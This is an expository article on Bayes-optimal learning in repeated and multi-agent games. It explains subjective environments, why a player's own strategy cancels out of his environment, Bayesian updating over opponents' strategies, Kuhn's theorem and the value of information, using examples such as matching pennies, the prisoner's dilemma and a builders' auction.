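# Bayes-optimal play in games where each player faces a subjective environment

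## What is the setting, and what does each player see?

Game theory studies decisions whose results depend on what several people choose. Its best-known account of how they should choose is an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own. A separate problem is how players who do not know one another's strategies would come to play an equilibrium, and Bayes-optimal play is one approach to it. A Bayes-optimal player assigns probabilities to everything he is unsure of, revises them as evidence arrives, and chooses whatever earns the most on average according to those probabilities. This is difficult because the other players may be doing the same, so his beliefs are about people whose behaviour depends on their beliefs about him.

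Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied Bayes-optimal players in an infinitely repeated game, where each player knows his own payoffs and starts with beliefs about his opponents' strategies. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, approached the problem from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI research that studies learning to act by trial and error. Their format for a game covers both players who know the game and players who do not.

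### A round of play

The game has any number n of players. In each round, all players choose their actions simultaneously. The game then produces a percept for each player, consisting of an observation and a numerical reward. Each player sees only his own action and percept before the next round begins.

Suppose three builders bid for a repair contract every week. Each builder's action is his bid, and his percept is whether he won and how much profit he made. He never learns what the other two bid.

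Leike and colleagues write A for the set of actions and E for the set of percepts, both finite, and define a game as a function

σ : (Aⁿ × Eⁿ)∗ × Aⁿ → Δ(Eⁿ)

The first bracket is the joint history, which contains every player's actions and percepts in all rounds so far (the star stands for any finite number of rounds). The Aⁿ after it is the joint action of the current round. The output is a probability distribution over lists of percepts, with one percept per player, and Δ denotes the set of such distributions. So σ(e | h, a) is the probability that the players receive the percepts e = (e_1, …, e_n) after the joint history h and the current actions a = (a_1, …, a_n).

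There are few restrictions on σ. It can depend on the whole past. For example, a builder who bids too low in March and goes bankrupt gains nothing from any later bid. It also produces all the players' percepts together, so they can be correlated, as when two card players are dealt hands from one deck and never both hold the ace of spades.

Player i's *private history*, h_i, is the sequence of his own actions and percepts. For example, a builder's private history after two weeks might be: bid 90, lost, profit 0; bid 80, won, profit 5. A *strategy* π_i assigns probabilities to actions after each private history, and π_i(a_i | h_i) is the probability of action a_i after h_i. "Bid 90, but drop to 85 after two losses in a row" and "toss a coin between 85 and 90 every week" are both strategies. A strategy fixes in advance how the player responds to every possible private history, so a procedure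 for learning about rivals is also a strategy.

Because the players choose simultaneously, the probability of a joint action is a product, π_1(a_1 | h_1) × … × π_n(a_n | h_n). Multiplying this by σ(e | h, a) gives the probability of the whole round, and multiplying over rounds gives the probability of any stretch of play. The product form excludes secret coordination within a round, but players can still coordinate using what they saw in earlier rounds. For example, if the game shows two players the same coin toss, both can act on it in the next round.

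### Reward over time

A player wants reward, but if play never ends, the total reward can be infinite. Leike and colleagues therefore multiply the reward of round t by a weight γ(t), called the discount, and require the weights to have a finite sum. The usual choice is geometric discounting, where γ(t) = γᵗ for a fixed γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten rounds away counts about a third as much as the same reward now, and the next 29 rounds have 95 per cent of the remaining weight. Setting the weight to zero after a given round covers games that end there.

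The *value* of a strategy from round t onwards is the expected discounted reward, divided by the total remaining weight Γ(t) = γ(t) + γ(t+1) + …:

value = expectation of [γ(t) r(t) + γ(t+1) r(t+1) + …] / Γ(t)

where r(t) is the player's reward in round t. The division makes value a weighted average of rewards, and a player who earns 1 in every round has value 1 at any point of the game. Without it, values would shrink towards zero as the rounds went by, and "close to the best attainable" would come to mean nothing.

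Game theorists and reinforcement-learning researchers have separate words for most of these things. Leike and colleagues supply a dictionary:

| Game theory | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| player | agent |
| strategy | policy |
| pure strategy (no randomising) | deterministic policy |
| mixed strategy (randomising) | stochastic policy |
| payoff, utility | reward |
| infinite extensive-form game | multi-agent environment |
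| path of play | infinite history |

"Extensive-form" is the game theorist's term for a game that he describes move by move, as a branching tree.

### Two small games

In *matching pennies*, each of two players shows one side of a coin. The first player wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. In both tables below, the first player picks the row, and his reward is listed first in each cell.

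| | heads | tails |
|---|---|---|
| **heads** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **tails** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In this game, σ gives probability 1 to the rewards (1, 0) when the two actions agree and probability 1 to (0, 1) when they differ, whatever the joint history. The observations are empty, but each player can work out the other's action from their own action and reward. For example, a first player who showed heads and won knows that the second player also showed heads.

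In the *prisoner's dilemma* each player either cooperates or defects.

| | cooperate | defect |
|---|---|---|
| **cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, defecting gives a higher reward whatever the other player does (4 against 3, or 1 against 0), yet two defectors each get less than two cooperators. Leike and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1. Dividing the rewards here by four brings them into that range, as Leike does in his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). He points out that multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change the optimal strategies. Dividing by four does shrink losses, however, so a loss of 0.4 on the table's scale is a loss of 0.1 on Leike's.

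### Repeated games, perfect monitoring and turns

Both games become *repeated games* when the players play them again every round. In terms of σ, a repeated game uses the same table every round to set rewards from the current joint action alone. Past rounds can therefore affect play only through the players' memory of them.

*Perfect monitoring* means that every player observes every other player's action after each round. It restricts the observations that σ may produce. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, describe how this works in Kalai and Lehrer's setting, where player i's percept is the list of the other players' actions, from which he can calculate his reward because he knows his own payoff table. All the private histories then hold the same information in a different order. The builders'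 auction lacks perfect monitoring, since a builder who lost with a bid of 90 cannot tell whether the winner bid 89 or 60.

Turn-based games such as chess can be represented in a format where all players move at once. *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* (Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues, 2019) does this by giving a player who is not on turn a single action, "noop", which does nothing. If the set of actions has to stay the same in every round, σ can instead ignore what the waiting player picks, with the same effect. A turn-based game is then a simultaneous game in which only one player's choice makes a difference at each point. *ATLsc with partial observation* (2015), a paper on a logic for reasoning about strategies, describes turn-based games in nearly these terms.

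A simultaneous game can also be turned into a sequential one. *ATLsc with partial observation* does this by having the players move one after another and hiding the intermediate positions, so that nobody learns anything from moving later. *Agent Environment Cycle Games* (2020) has a similar construction, in which the game queues up N players' actions over N steps and resolves them together in one further step. Moves therefore count as simultaneous if each player chooses without knowing the others' current choices, whether or not the moves happen at the same time.

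Chance needs no special treatment. Kovařík and colleagues note that the dealer in a card game can be modelled either as an extra player with a fixed, publicly known strategy or as part of the rules. In σ, the dealer is part of the rules. The format excludes games in which a player loses track of time or has to forget something he once knew, because a private history only grows and always shows how many rounds have passed. Kovařík and colleagues argue that no game people play in the real world has these features, so the loss is small. A more noticeable restriction is that the percept always includes the reward, whereas their model allows for a thief who takes a wallet without looking inside and so does not know how well he has done.

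### Best responses and equilibrium

How well a strategy does depends on what the others play. The game and the other players' actual strategies together form player i's *subjective environment*, σ_i. A *best response* is a strategy with the highest attainable value in that environment. In matching pennies, the first player's best response to an opponent who always shows heads is to always show heads. An *ε-best response* is a strategy whose value is less than ε below the highest attainable, for some small ε > 0.

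A set of strategies, one per player, is a *Nash equilibrium* if each is a best response to the others, and an *ε-Nash equilibrium* if each is an ε-best response. Matching pennies has exactly one Nash equilibrium, in which both players toss a fair coin every round. Leike explains that if one player favours a side, the other's best response is to exploit this every time, and the first would then do better by switching sides. An ε-Nash equilibrium allows small deviations from fair play. Suppose the first player tosses a fair coin while the second shows heads 52 per cent of the time. The first player earns 0.50 on average and could earn 0.52 by always showing heads, while the second cannot improve. The largest possible gain is 0.02, so this is an ε-Nash equilibrium for ε = 0.03 but not for ε = 0.01.

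The repeated prisoner's dilemma has many equilibria. One is for both players to always defect, since neither gains by cooperating. Another, for all but very impatient players, is lasting cooperation, with both following a "grim trigger" rule of cooperating until the other defects and then defecting forever. Under geometric discounting, following this rule is worth 3. A player who defects at once gets 4 in that round and at most 1 in each later round, which is worth at most 4(1 − γ) + γ = 4 − 3γ. This is no better than 3 as long as γ is at least 1/3.

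### Learning from percepts

A player who does not know what he faces can list the possibilities, give each a prior probability, and revise the probabilities by *Bayes' rule*:

new probability of a possibility = old probability × probability of the percepts under that possibility / overall probability of the percepts

The overall probability in the denominator is the average over all the possibilities, weighted by their old probabilities. The player takes his own actions as given and treats the percepts as evidence. Suppose the first player in matching pennies thinks his opponent is equally likely to be always showing heads or tossing a fair coin each round. He shows heads three times and wins each time. The percepts had probability 1 under the first possibility and 1/8 under the second, so the probability that the opponent always shows heads rises from 1/2 to (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/16) = 8/9. A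 single loss after showing heads would reduce it to zero permanently. Evidence also can't raise the probability of a strategy that the player gave probability zero at the start, even if his opponent is using it.

Bayes' rule does not supply the list of possibilities or the prior, and neither does equilibrium. An equilibrium specifies a strategy for every player, but each player controls only his own. Wyeth and colleagues object that it is not clear why players should learn to play any particular equilibrium strategy. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player who has resolved to play an equilibrium still does not know whether to cooperate. A builder bidding for the first time may not even know how the client picks the winner. What should a player do if he does not know the others' strategies or, perhaps, the game?

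## How do the game and the other players combine into one player's environment?

A player who does not know the others' strategies still gets evidence from the percept he receives after each action. To him, the game and the other players act as a single system that takes his action each round and returns a percept. Reinforcement-learning researchers call such a system an *environment*. Formally, an environment gives the probability of each percept given the player's private history and current action. Player i's subjective environment σ_i is the one that results from the actual game and the other players' actual strategies.

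### Other players as parts of a machine

A programmer who knows how the client in the builders' auction picks a winner, and what strategies builders 2 and 3 use, can write a program for builder 1 to bid against. Each week the program takes his bid, draws a bid for each rival from that rival's strategy, and applies the client's rule to all three. It then shows builder 1 his own result and stores everything else, because the rivals' later bids may depend on it. Whatever builder 1 did, he couldn't tell the program from the real auction. Wyeth and colleagues point out that such a program exists whenever the game and the opponents' strategies are computable, so the subjective environment is then computable too.

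*Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) describes the same reduction. Given every policy but one, the remaining player has a single-player problem whose hidden state includes the other policies. The programmer can also absorb the rivals one at a time. Absorbing builder 3 leaves a two-player auction, and then absorbing builder 2 leaves builder 1's subjective environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) defines this step in general, as fixing the policies of some players in a game to get a game with fewer players.

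In Leike's example, the second player in matching pennies always shows heads, so the first player's subjective environment pays 1 for heads and 0 for tails with certainty. A vending machine with the same payouts would give the first player the same environment. Likewise, matching pennies against someone who tosses a fair coin is the same environment as a slot machine with two levers that each pay out half the time. Player i's best responses depend only on the subjective environment σ_i, so they are the same against the opponent as with the equivalent machine.

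### The probability of a joint history

The programmer can see what her program has stored, but builder 1 cannot. She has to average over everything he hasn't seen to find the percept probabilities given only what he has seen.

The calculation starts from the probability of the joint history h, which is the product of the players' action probabilities and the game's percept probabilities over all rounds. These factors can go into two groups:

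P(h) = S_i(h_i) × R_i(h)

S_i(h_i) is the product of player i's own factors, π_i(a_i | h_i), over all rounds. It depends only on i's private history, because i's strategy can respond to nothing else. R_i(h) is the product of all the other factors, from the game and from the other players, and it depends on the whole joint history.

*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) uses a similar grouping for poker. The probability of a history is a chance factor times one factor per player, and each player's factor depends only on what that player knows. For two players with two private cards each, a program needs only one number per player and hand to record how the players' strategies affect the probabilities of the deals. This takes 2,652 numbers, less than a hundredth of the number of deals.

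Many joint histories can lie behind one private history. In the auction, for instance, builder 1 never learns his rivals' bids. The probability of his private history is the sum of P(h) over all joint histories h that agree with it:

P_i(h_i) = Σ P(h) = S_i(h_i) × W_i(h_i), where W_i(h_i) = Σ R_i(h)

S_i(h_i) has the same value for every h in the sum, so it factors out. The remaining factor, W_i(h_i), is the probability of the percepts in h_i if player i takes the actions in h_i, regardless of why it takes them.

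### Why the player's own strategy drops out

The subjective environment is the conditional probability of player i's next percept e_i, given his private history h_i and his current action a_i. As with any conditional probability, it is a fraction:

σ_i(e_i | h_i, a_i) = P_i(h_i a_i e_i) / P_i(h_i a_i)

The numerator is the probability of the private history with the new action and percept added. By the grouping above, it equals

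S_i(h_i) × π_i(a_i | h_i) × W_i(h_i a_i e_i)

The denominator is the probability of the private history with only the new action added. It also includes a sum over the other players' current actions, whose probabilities add up to 1 after any joint history, so it equals

S_i(h_i) × π_i(a_i | h_i) × W_i(h_i)

The first two factors are the same above and below the line. Cancelling them leaves

σ_i(e_i | h_i, a_i) = W_i(h_i a_i e_i) / W_i(h_i)

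Player i's strategy cancels out of σ_i. Wyeth and colleagues work through the cancellation in full because σ_i would not otherwise qualify as an environment. If σ_i changed with the strategy that player i tried in it, "the best strategy in σ_i" would have no fixed meaning.

Player i's environment σ_i does not depend on his policy π_i. Leike wrote in his thesis that it does, because the other players' actions may depend on player i's. But σ_i already takes player i's actions as inputs. If player i's private history includes a bid of 90 last week, it makes no difference to σ_i whether he bids 90 every week or picked the number by rolling dice.

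A player's environment can depend strongly on that player's actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose player 2 cooperates until player 1 defects and then defects forever, a rule called grim trigger. Player 1's subjective environment gives a reward of 3 for each round of cooperation before the first defection and 4 for that defection. In every later round, it gives 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. These rewards are the same whether or not player 1 intends to cooperate.

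Poker offers a more familiar example of the cancellation. *Double Neural Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018), a paper on computing strategies for games with hidden information, proves that a player's probabilities for the opponent's hidden cards do not depend on his own strategy. If he has just raised and the opponent has called, he should ask which hands this opponent would call a raise with. How often he raises with cards like his own matters only if the opponent's strategy takes it into account, in which case it enters through the opponent's factor.

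Player i's rewards are part of his private history, and P_i gives every private history its correct probability. His expected discounted reward in the game therefore equals the value of his strategy in σ_i, as Wyeth and colleagues note. This makes finding a best response a single-player problem. Leike and colleagues add that every environment has an optimal strategy that never randomises, given their finite sets, bounded rewards and discounting.

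The reduction also lets theorems about one player carry over to many. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) uses the same definition of σ_i and applies a result about a single learner to each player's subjective environment to show that each player comes close to optimal play with probability 1, under certain conditions on his predictions. Since there are finitely many players, all of them do so with probability 1.

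### Independent choices and shared signals

The cancellation requires that player i's choice carry no information beyond what is in his private history. This is guaranteed when players move simultaneously and independently, because each player then contributes a separate factor to the probability of each round.

Suppose instead that before each round of matching pennies, a friend tosses a coin and whispers the result to both players. The whisper is not part of the game, so it appears in neither player's private history. Player 2 always shows the side that came up. Player 1's chance of winning when he shows heads then depends on his own strategy. If he also copies the coin, the chance is 1, because he shows heads only when player 2 does. If he ignores the coin and always shows heads, the chance is 1/2. The two players' probabilities therefore do not separate, and σ_1 is not an environment.

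This can be fixed by making the coin part of the game, so that σ tosses it and includes the result in both players' observations at the end of the previous round. Player 1's private history then contains the toss. After heads, showing heads wins with probability 1 and showing tails wins with probability 0, whatever strategy player 1 follows. Giving a signal for the first real round requires an extra opening round in which actions have no effect and rewards have no weight. The same method works when the players receive different but related signals, since σ can produce correlated percepts.

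A player may also believe that his choice is evidence about the others' simultaneous choices when the game contains no such signal, but that belief does not change σ_i.

Private coin tosses need no special treatment, because a random choice among strategies is equivalent to a single strategy that randomises as it goes along. Wyeth and colleagues cite Kuhn's theorem, a classic result in game theory, for this equivalence. For example, suppose player 2 tosses a coin before the game and shows the resulting side in every round. He could equivalently pick a side at random in the first round and repeat his own last action from then on.

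The player's environment also depends on whether he has *perfect recall*, meaning that he never forgets what he has observed or done. Kroer and Sandholm (2014), in *Imperfect-Recall Abstractions with Bounds in Games*, explain that a player without perfect recall can affect the probabilities of situations he cannot tell apart. For example, suppose player 2 copies player 1's previous action, and player 1 forgets what that action was. If player 1 shows heads 90 per cent of the time, he should expect heads from player 2 with probability 0.9, but if he shows heads half the time, he should expect it with probability 0.5. His predictions therefore depend on his own strategy. A private history that records every action and percept prevents this.

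### Histories with probability zero

A fraction has no value when its denominator is zero, and a private history can have probability zero for two different reasons.

A history can have probability zero because player i's own strategy avoids it. A player who always cooperates never reaches a history in which he has defected, but he has to know what defecting would bring to judge whether cooperating is a best response. The original fraction is 0/0 there, but the reduced one, W_i(h_i a_i e_i) / W_i(h_i), still has a value, because W_i contains only the game's and the other players' factors. Calculating the original fraction with any strategy that gives every action positive probability yields the same value, because the strategy's own factors cancel.

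The other reason is that the game and the other players never produce the percepts in question. If player 2 always shows heads, player 1 cannot lose by showing heads. W_i is then also zero, and both fractions are undefined. Wyeth and colleagues require an environment to specify percept probabilities only after histories that have positive probability given the actions. After other histories, any numbers can be used, since they multiply a probability that is already zero. Kroer and Sandholm use the same condition. They calculate a player's value wherever chance and the other players give positive probability, even if the player could get there only by his own mistake, and set it to zero everywhere else.

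In a repeated game with perfect monitoring, a player's private history reveals the joint history. A natural way to fill the remaining gaps is therefore to apply the others' strategies from that joint history on, even after a move to which those strategies gave probability zero. With private observations this may not be possible, because several joint histories could have produced the probability-zero percept and nothing determines their relative probabilities.

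### A simple opponent behind a noisy signal

Private observations can turn a simple opponent into a complicated environment. Suppose player 2 chooses H or T (heads or tails) with equal probability in the first round, and afterwards repeats his last action with probability 0.9. Player 1 does not see these actions, but at the end of each round he sees a signal, H or T, that matches player 2's action with probability 0.8. Player 1's reward is 1 if his own action matches the signal and 0 otherwise, so the reward gives him no further information about player 2.

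Suppose the first signal is H. Both actions were equally likely beforehand, so player 2 chose H with probability 0.8. He chooses H next if he chose H and repeats it, or if he chose T and switches:

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

This is the probability of player 2's next *action*, whereas the subjective environment gives the probability of player 1's next *percept*. Because the signal may be wrong again, the next signal is H with probability 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644.

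Four sequences of player 2's actions could have produced the two signals player 1 has seen. The weight of each sequence is the product of player 2's factors and the game's factors. For example, if player 2 chose H twice and both signals were H, the weight is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.288.

| player 2's actions | weight if the signals were H, H | weight if the signals were T, H |
|---|---|---|
| H, H | 0.288 | 0.072 |
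| H, T | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| T, H | 0.008 | 0.032 |
| T, T | 0.018 | 0.072 |
| **sum** | **0.322** | **0.178** |

The sum in each column is W_1 for that private history. Given the signals H, H, player 2's last action was H with probability (0.288 + 0.008) / 0.322 = 0.919, so his next action is H with probability 0.919 × 0.9 + 0.081 × 0.1 = 0.835. Given T, H, the same steps give 0.584 for the last action and 0.567 for the next.

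Player 1's strategy would not change any of this. If he chooses H with probability 0.3 each round and has done so twice, every weight in the table gets an extra factor of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Each sum gets the same factor, so the ratios do not change.

Longer histories follow the same pattern. Let q be the probability that player 2 chooses H in the coming round. If the signal for that round is H, the new value of q, for the round after it, is

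0.1 + 0.8 × [0.8q / (0.8q + 0.2(1 − q))]

The bracket is Bayes' rule for the action that player 2 has just taken, and the rest allows for his switching. For a T signal, 0.8 and 0.2 change places inside the bracket. Starting from q = 0.5, this gives:

| signals so far | player 2's next action is H | player 1's next signal is H |
|---|---|---|
| H | 0.740 | 0.644 |
| H, H | 0.835 | 0.701 |
| T, H | 0.567 | 0.540 |
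| H, T, H | 0.702 | 0.621 |
| T, T, H | 0.453 | 0.472 |

The last two rows both end with the signals T then H, but player 1 should choose a different action in each. After H, T, H he should choose H, because the next signal is more likely to be H. After T, T, H he should choose T, because the two earlier T signals make it more likely that the H was an error. A player who looked only at the last two signals would have to choose the same action in both cases and would get one wrong.

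The first signal never becomes irrelevant. After H, H, H, player 2's next action is H with probability 0.862, compared with 0.772 after T, H, H. One more H signal in each case narrows the gap from 0.090 to 0.024, and a T signal after that widens it to 0.038. No run of signals closes the gap, because a higher q always leads to a higher updated q, whichever signal arrives.

If player 1 could see player 2's actions, he would need to remember only the last round. The next action would be H with probability 0.9 after an H and 0.1 after a T, whatever came before. Earlier signals are useful only because they help player 1 infer player 2's last action, which he cannot see. They would also be useless if player 2 tossed a fresh coin every round, because his last action would not help predict the next one. The distant past matters here because player 2's hidden action in each round affects his action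 in the next.

In general, the state of one player's environment includes the other players' private histories, because their strategies depend on those histories. *Combining a Meta-Policy and Monte-Carlo Planning for Scalable Type-Based Reasoning* (2023) applies this in a planner that keeps probabilities for the state of the game, the other players' policies and their histories. Together, these three form the hidden state of a single-player problem.

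In the noisy-signal example, the single number q summarises all of player 1's past signals, because player 2's choice depends only on his own last action. If an opponent's choice depends on his whole private history, the summary may need a probability for every history he could have. With two actions and two percepts per round, there are four possible histories after one round and more than a million after ten.

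### "Subjective" does not mean "believed"

A player's subjective environment is subjective only in that it describes the game from that player's position. It contains the true rules and the other players' true strategies, even though the player may know neither. If player 1 wrongly thinks that player 2 tosses a fair coin every round, he will expect an H signal with probability 0.5 after every history. But after a first H signal, the probability of another under his subjective environment σ_1 is still 0.644.

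Game theorists also use the word "subjective" in nearly the opposite sense. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Subjective Games and Equilibria*, call a game subjective when players rely on their own assessments in place of objective knowledge they lack. Such assessments belong in the believed environment ξ_i, a weighted mixture of the environments that player i considers possible.

The formula for a player's environment σ_i can look almost identical to the formula for the player's prediction of it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, also writes one agent's stream of observations as a sum over hidden states and the other agents' actions, and describes the stream as non-Markovian, meaning the latest observation and action are not enough to predict the next observation. However, its formula uses the agent's estimates of the others' policies instead of their actual policies,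 so the result is a prediction that may be wrong. The formula would give σ_i if it used the true policies and the true game.

Players can be wrong about more than probabilities. Arslan and Yüksel (2020), in *Subjective Equilibria under Beliefs of Exogenous Uncertainty in Stochastic Dynamic Games*, consider players who treat some conditions as outside influences, although all the players' decisions determine them. Suppose a player facing the grim trigger rule makes this mistake and assumes his opponent will cooperate whatever he does. He expects to earn 4 in every round by defecting, but with γ = 0.9, always defecting is worth only 1.3 in his subjective environment, while always cooperating is worth 3.

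## What is a Bayes-optimal strategy when the environment is unknown?

A player who knows the game and the others' strategies can work out his subjective environment σ_i and choose a strategy with the highest value in it. Leike and colleagues call such players informed. An informed player may still have to make inferences. In the noisy-signal example, he knows how player 2 picks actions but must estimate player 2's last action from the signals.

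A *learning* player does not know his opponents' strategies and may not know which game he is in, so he maximises value in his believed environment ξ_i rather than in σ_i. A strategy that does this is *Bayes-optimal*. He cannot always do as well as the informed player. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the best first move is to defect against an opponent who always defects and to cooperate against one who follows grim trigger. A player who cannot tell the two apart before the first round has to play that round the same way against both.

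### The believed environment

Wyeth and colleagues give the learning player a prior over pairs, each consisting of a possible game and a possible strategy for each opponent. Each pair produces an environment ν, just as the actual game and strategies produce σ_i. If two pairs produce the same environment, their probabilities are added.

Suppose builder 1 can do a job at a cost of 75 and is deciding whether to bid 80 or 85, for a profit of 5 or 10 if he wins. The cheaper of his two rivals bids the same amount every week, but builder 1 does not know whether it is 83 or 88. He also does not know whether the client hires the lowest bidder or always hires builder 2, who is the client's cousin. He considers the four combinations equally likely.

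| client hires | cheaper rival bids | builder 1 wins with | prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| the lowest bidder | 83 | 80 only | 1/4 |
| the lowest bidder | 88 | 80 or 85 | 1/4 |
| always the cousin | 83 | neither | 1/4 |
| always the cousin | 88 | neither | 1/4 |

The last two rows are different pairs but the same environment for builder 1, which has a prior of 1/2. He can never find out which of the two rows is true, and he doesn't need to, since it makes no difference to his results.

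The posterior follows from Bayes' rule. Write w(ν) for the prior probability of ν, and W_ν(h_i) for the probability that ν produces the percepts in h_i if the player takes the actions in h_i. Then

w(ν | h_i) = w(ν) × W_ν(h_i) / Σ w(ν′) × W_ν′(h_i)

where the sum runs over all the environments the player considers possible. The believed environment averages their predictions using these weights:

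ξ_i(e_i | h_i, a_i) = Σ w(ν | h_i) × ν(e_i | h_i, a_i)

If builder 1 bids 85 and loses, he can rule out the second row. The remaining probabilities of 1/4 and 1/2 become 1/3 and 2/3. The loss makes the cousin more likely, so he now thinks a bid of 80 would win with probability 1/3, down from 1/2, even though he has never tried it.

The weights change as evidence arrives, but ξ_i itself does not. Substituting the first formula into the second gives

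ξ_i(e_i | h_i, a_i) = Σ w(ν) × W_ν(h_i a_i e_i) / Σ w(ν) × W_ν(h_i)

which has the same form as the fraction that defined σ_i. The believed environment is therefore a single fixed environment in which later percepts depend on earlier ones, and results about single environments apply to it.

These formulas work with any prior. Leike describes a general-purpose prior that gives each environment a probability proportional to 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest program for that environment. When this prior covers a very broad class of environments, the Bayes-optimal strategy is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal general learner.

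### Uncertainty about one opponent as a single strategy

A player who is unsure which strategy his opponent uses can treat the opponent as having drawn a strategy by lottery and kept the result secret. By Kuhn's theorem, he can replace this lottery with a single strategy that randomises move by move. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) states that this holds whatever strategies the other players use.

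Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, give a formula for this strategy. If the lottery picks strategy k with probability w_k, the single strategy takes action a after history h with probability

Σ w_k × S_k(h a) / Σ w_k × S_k(h)

where S_k(h) is the product of the probabilities that strategy k gives to the actions in h. This amounts to updating the weights on the strategies by Bayes' rule after each action and averaging their next moves.

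Suppose an opponent in matching pennies is equally likely to show heads every round or to toss a fair coin every round. This lottery over two strategies is equivalent to a single strategy that shows heads with probability 3/4 in the first round. After one, two and three heads in a row, the probability rises to 5/6, 9/10 and 17/18. After any tails, it stays at 1/2, because only the coin-tosser could have shown tails. Under the single strategy, the probability of heads in all of the first three rounds is 3/4 × 5/6 × 9/10 = 9/16. The lottery gives the same probability, 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/8 = 9/16.

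The merged strategy may be one that the player did not consider possible. In this example, neither candidate ever shows heads with probability 3/4. Wyeth and colleagues point out that a mixture of strategies from a class may fall outside the class for the same reason.

Kuhn's theorem depends on perfect recall. Suppose a player moves twice, left or right each time, and has forgotten his first move when he makes the second. A lottery over complete plans can make him go left twice or right twice with equal probability. He cannot do this by randomising separately at each move. To avoid going left and then right, he must either never start with left or always finish with left, and each of these rules out one of the two sequences. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (2021) proves that perfect recall is necessary in a more general class of games. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the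 Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) extends the theorem to players who are unaware of parts of the game.

A player with several opponents can replace each one by a single strategy only if his beliefs about them are independent, as Kalai and Lehrer assume. Suppose builder 1 suspects a cartel and thinks that his rivals either both bid 83 or both bid 88, with equal probability. If he modelled each rival separately as bidding 83 or 88 with probability 1/2, he would expect their first bids to differ half the time, which he thinks is impossible. He therefore needs a prior over combinations of strategies, which the formula for ξ_i allows.

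### Calculating the best strategy

The value of a strategy satisfies a recursion, which links its value now to its value one round later. Leike and colleagues state it in two steps. For a strategy π in an environment ν, after a private history h at the start of round t,

V(h) = Σ π(a | h) × V(h a)

V(h a) = Σ ν(e | h, a) × [γ(t) r(t) + Γ(t+1) V(h a e)] / Γ(t)

The first line averages over the player's own actions a, and the second averages over the percepts e that may follow, where r(t) is the reward in e. Under geometric discounting, the second line simplifies to the average of (1 − γ) times the current reward plus γ times the value afterwards. Wyeth and colleagues print the recursion without the factor Γ(t+1), which must be a slip, because without it a player who earned 1 in every round would not have value 1.

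To find the best strategy, the player replaces the average over his own actions with a maximum:

V*(h) = max over a of V*(h a)

The player still has to average over percepts, because he does not control them. The optimal value therefore alternates between a maximum over each round's actions and an average over that round's percepts. A learning player replaces ν with ξ_i. The value after each percept then uses the posterior he would have after that percept, so the calculation accounts for everything he might learn later.

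If the game ends after a fixed number of rounds, he can start with the last round and work backwards. Suppose builder 1 will bid for two weeks only and the profits of both weeks count equally. For each possible first week, he finds the best second bid:

| first bid | result | probability | best second bid | expected profit in week 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | won | 1/2 | 80 or 85 | 5 |
| 80 | lost | 1/2 | either | 0 |
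| 85 | won | 1/4 | 85 | 10 |
| 85 | lost | 3/4 | 80 | 1.67 |

Both bids have an expected profit of 2.5 in the first week. Starting with 80 adds 1/2 × 5 = 2.5 in the second week, for a total of 5. Starting with 85 adds 1/4 × 10 + 3/4 × 1.67 = 3.75, for a total of 6.25. The Bayes-optimal strategy is to bid 85 in the first week, then bid 85 again after a win or 80 after a loss.

This strategy never randomises, and a player never needs to. In the recursion, the value of a randomising strategy is an average of the values of the actions it might take, and an average cannot be higher than the highest of them. The player can therefore always pick one best action, or any of the best if several are tied. Alexander and colleagues conclude that an agent gains nothing from access to a genuine random number generator. Even in matching pennies, where equilibrium requires both players to toss fair coins,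 a player who thinks his opponent will always toss a fair coin can show heads every time and still be Bayes-optimal.

A game that never ends has no last round from which to start the calculation, but the player can ignore the distant future with little loss of value. Leike shows that with rewards between 0 and 1, stopping the calculation before round m changes the value by at most Γ(m)/Γ(t). For γ = 0.9, looking 44 rounds ahead keeps this error below 0.01. But with two actions and two percepts per round, there are about 3 × 10²⁶ possible histories of that length.

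*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Deep, Sparse Sampling* (2019) considers environments in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. In these environments, the player can treat the state and his posterior together as the state of a larger problem whose rules he knows. But according to *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014), finding the exact Bayes-optimal strategy this way is computationally intractable even for tiny problems, because the set of possible posteriors is continuous or has no upper limit on its size. Slot machines are a well-known exception. Leike cites a 1979 result by Gittins that lets a gambler compute one number for each machine separately and use those numbers to play the best strategy.

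### The value of information

Builder 1 expects the same first-week profit from both bids, and neither bid affects what his rivals or the client do later. The extra 1.25 from starting with 85 therefore comes entirely from what he learns. If he wins, he knows he can keep bidding 85, and if he loses, he knows he should drop to 80.

If he starts with 80 and loses, he also learns that the client always hires the cousin. But this knowledge doesn't help him, because no bid can win in that case, and after a win the two bids are equally good. *Model-Based Bayesian Exploration* (2013), which draws on Ronald Howard's 1966 work on the value of information, identifies two cases in which new knowledge is useful. It may show that an action the player thought inferior is the best, or that the action he thought best is inferior to another. If neither can happen, the knowledge cannot improve his choice.

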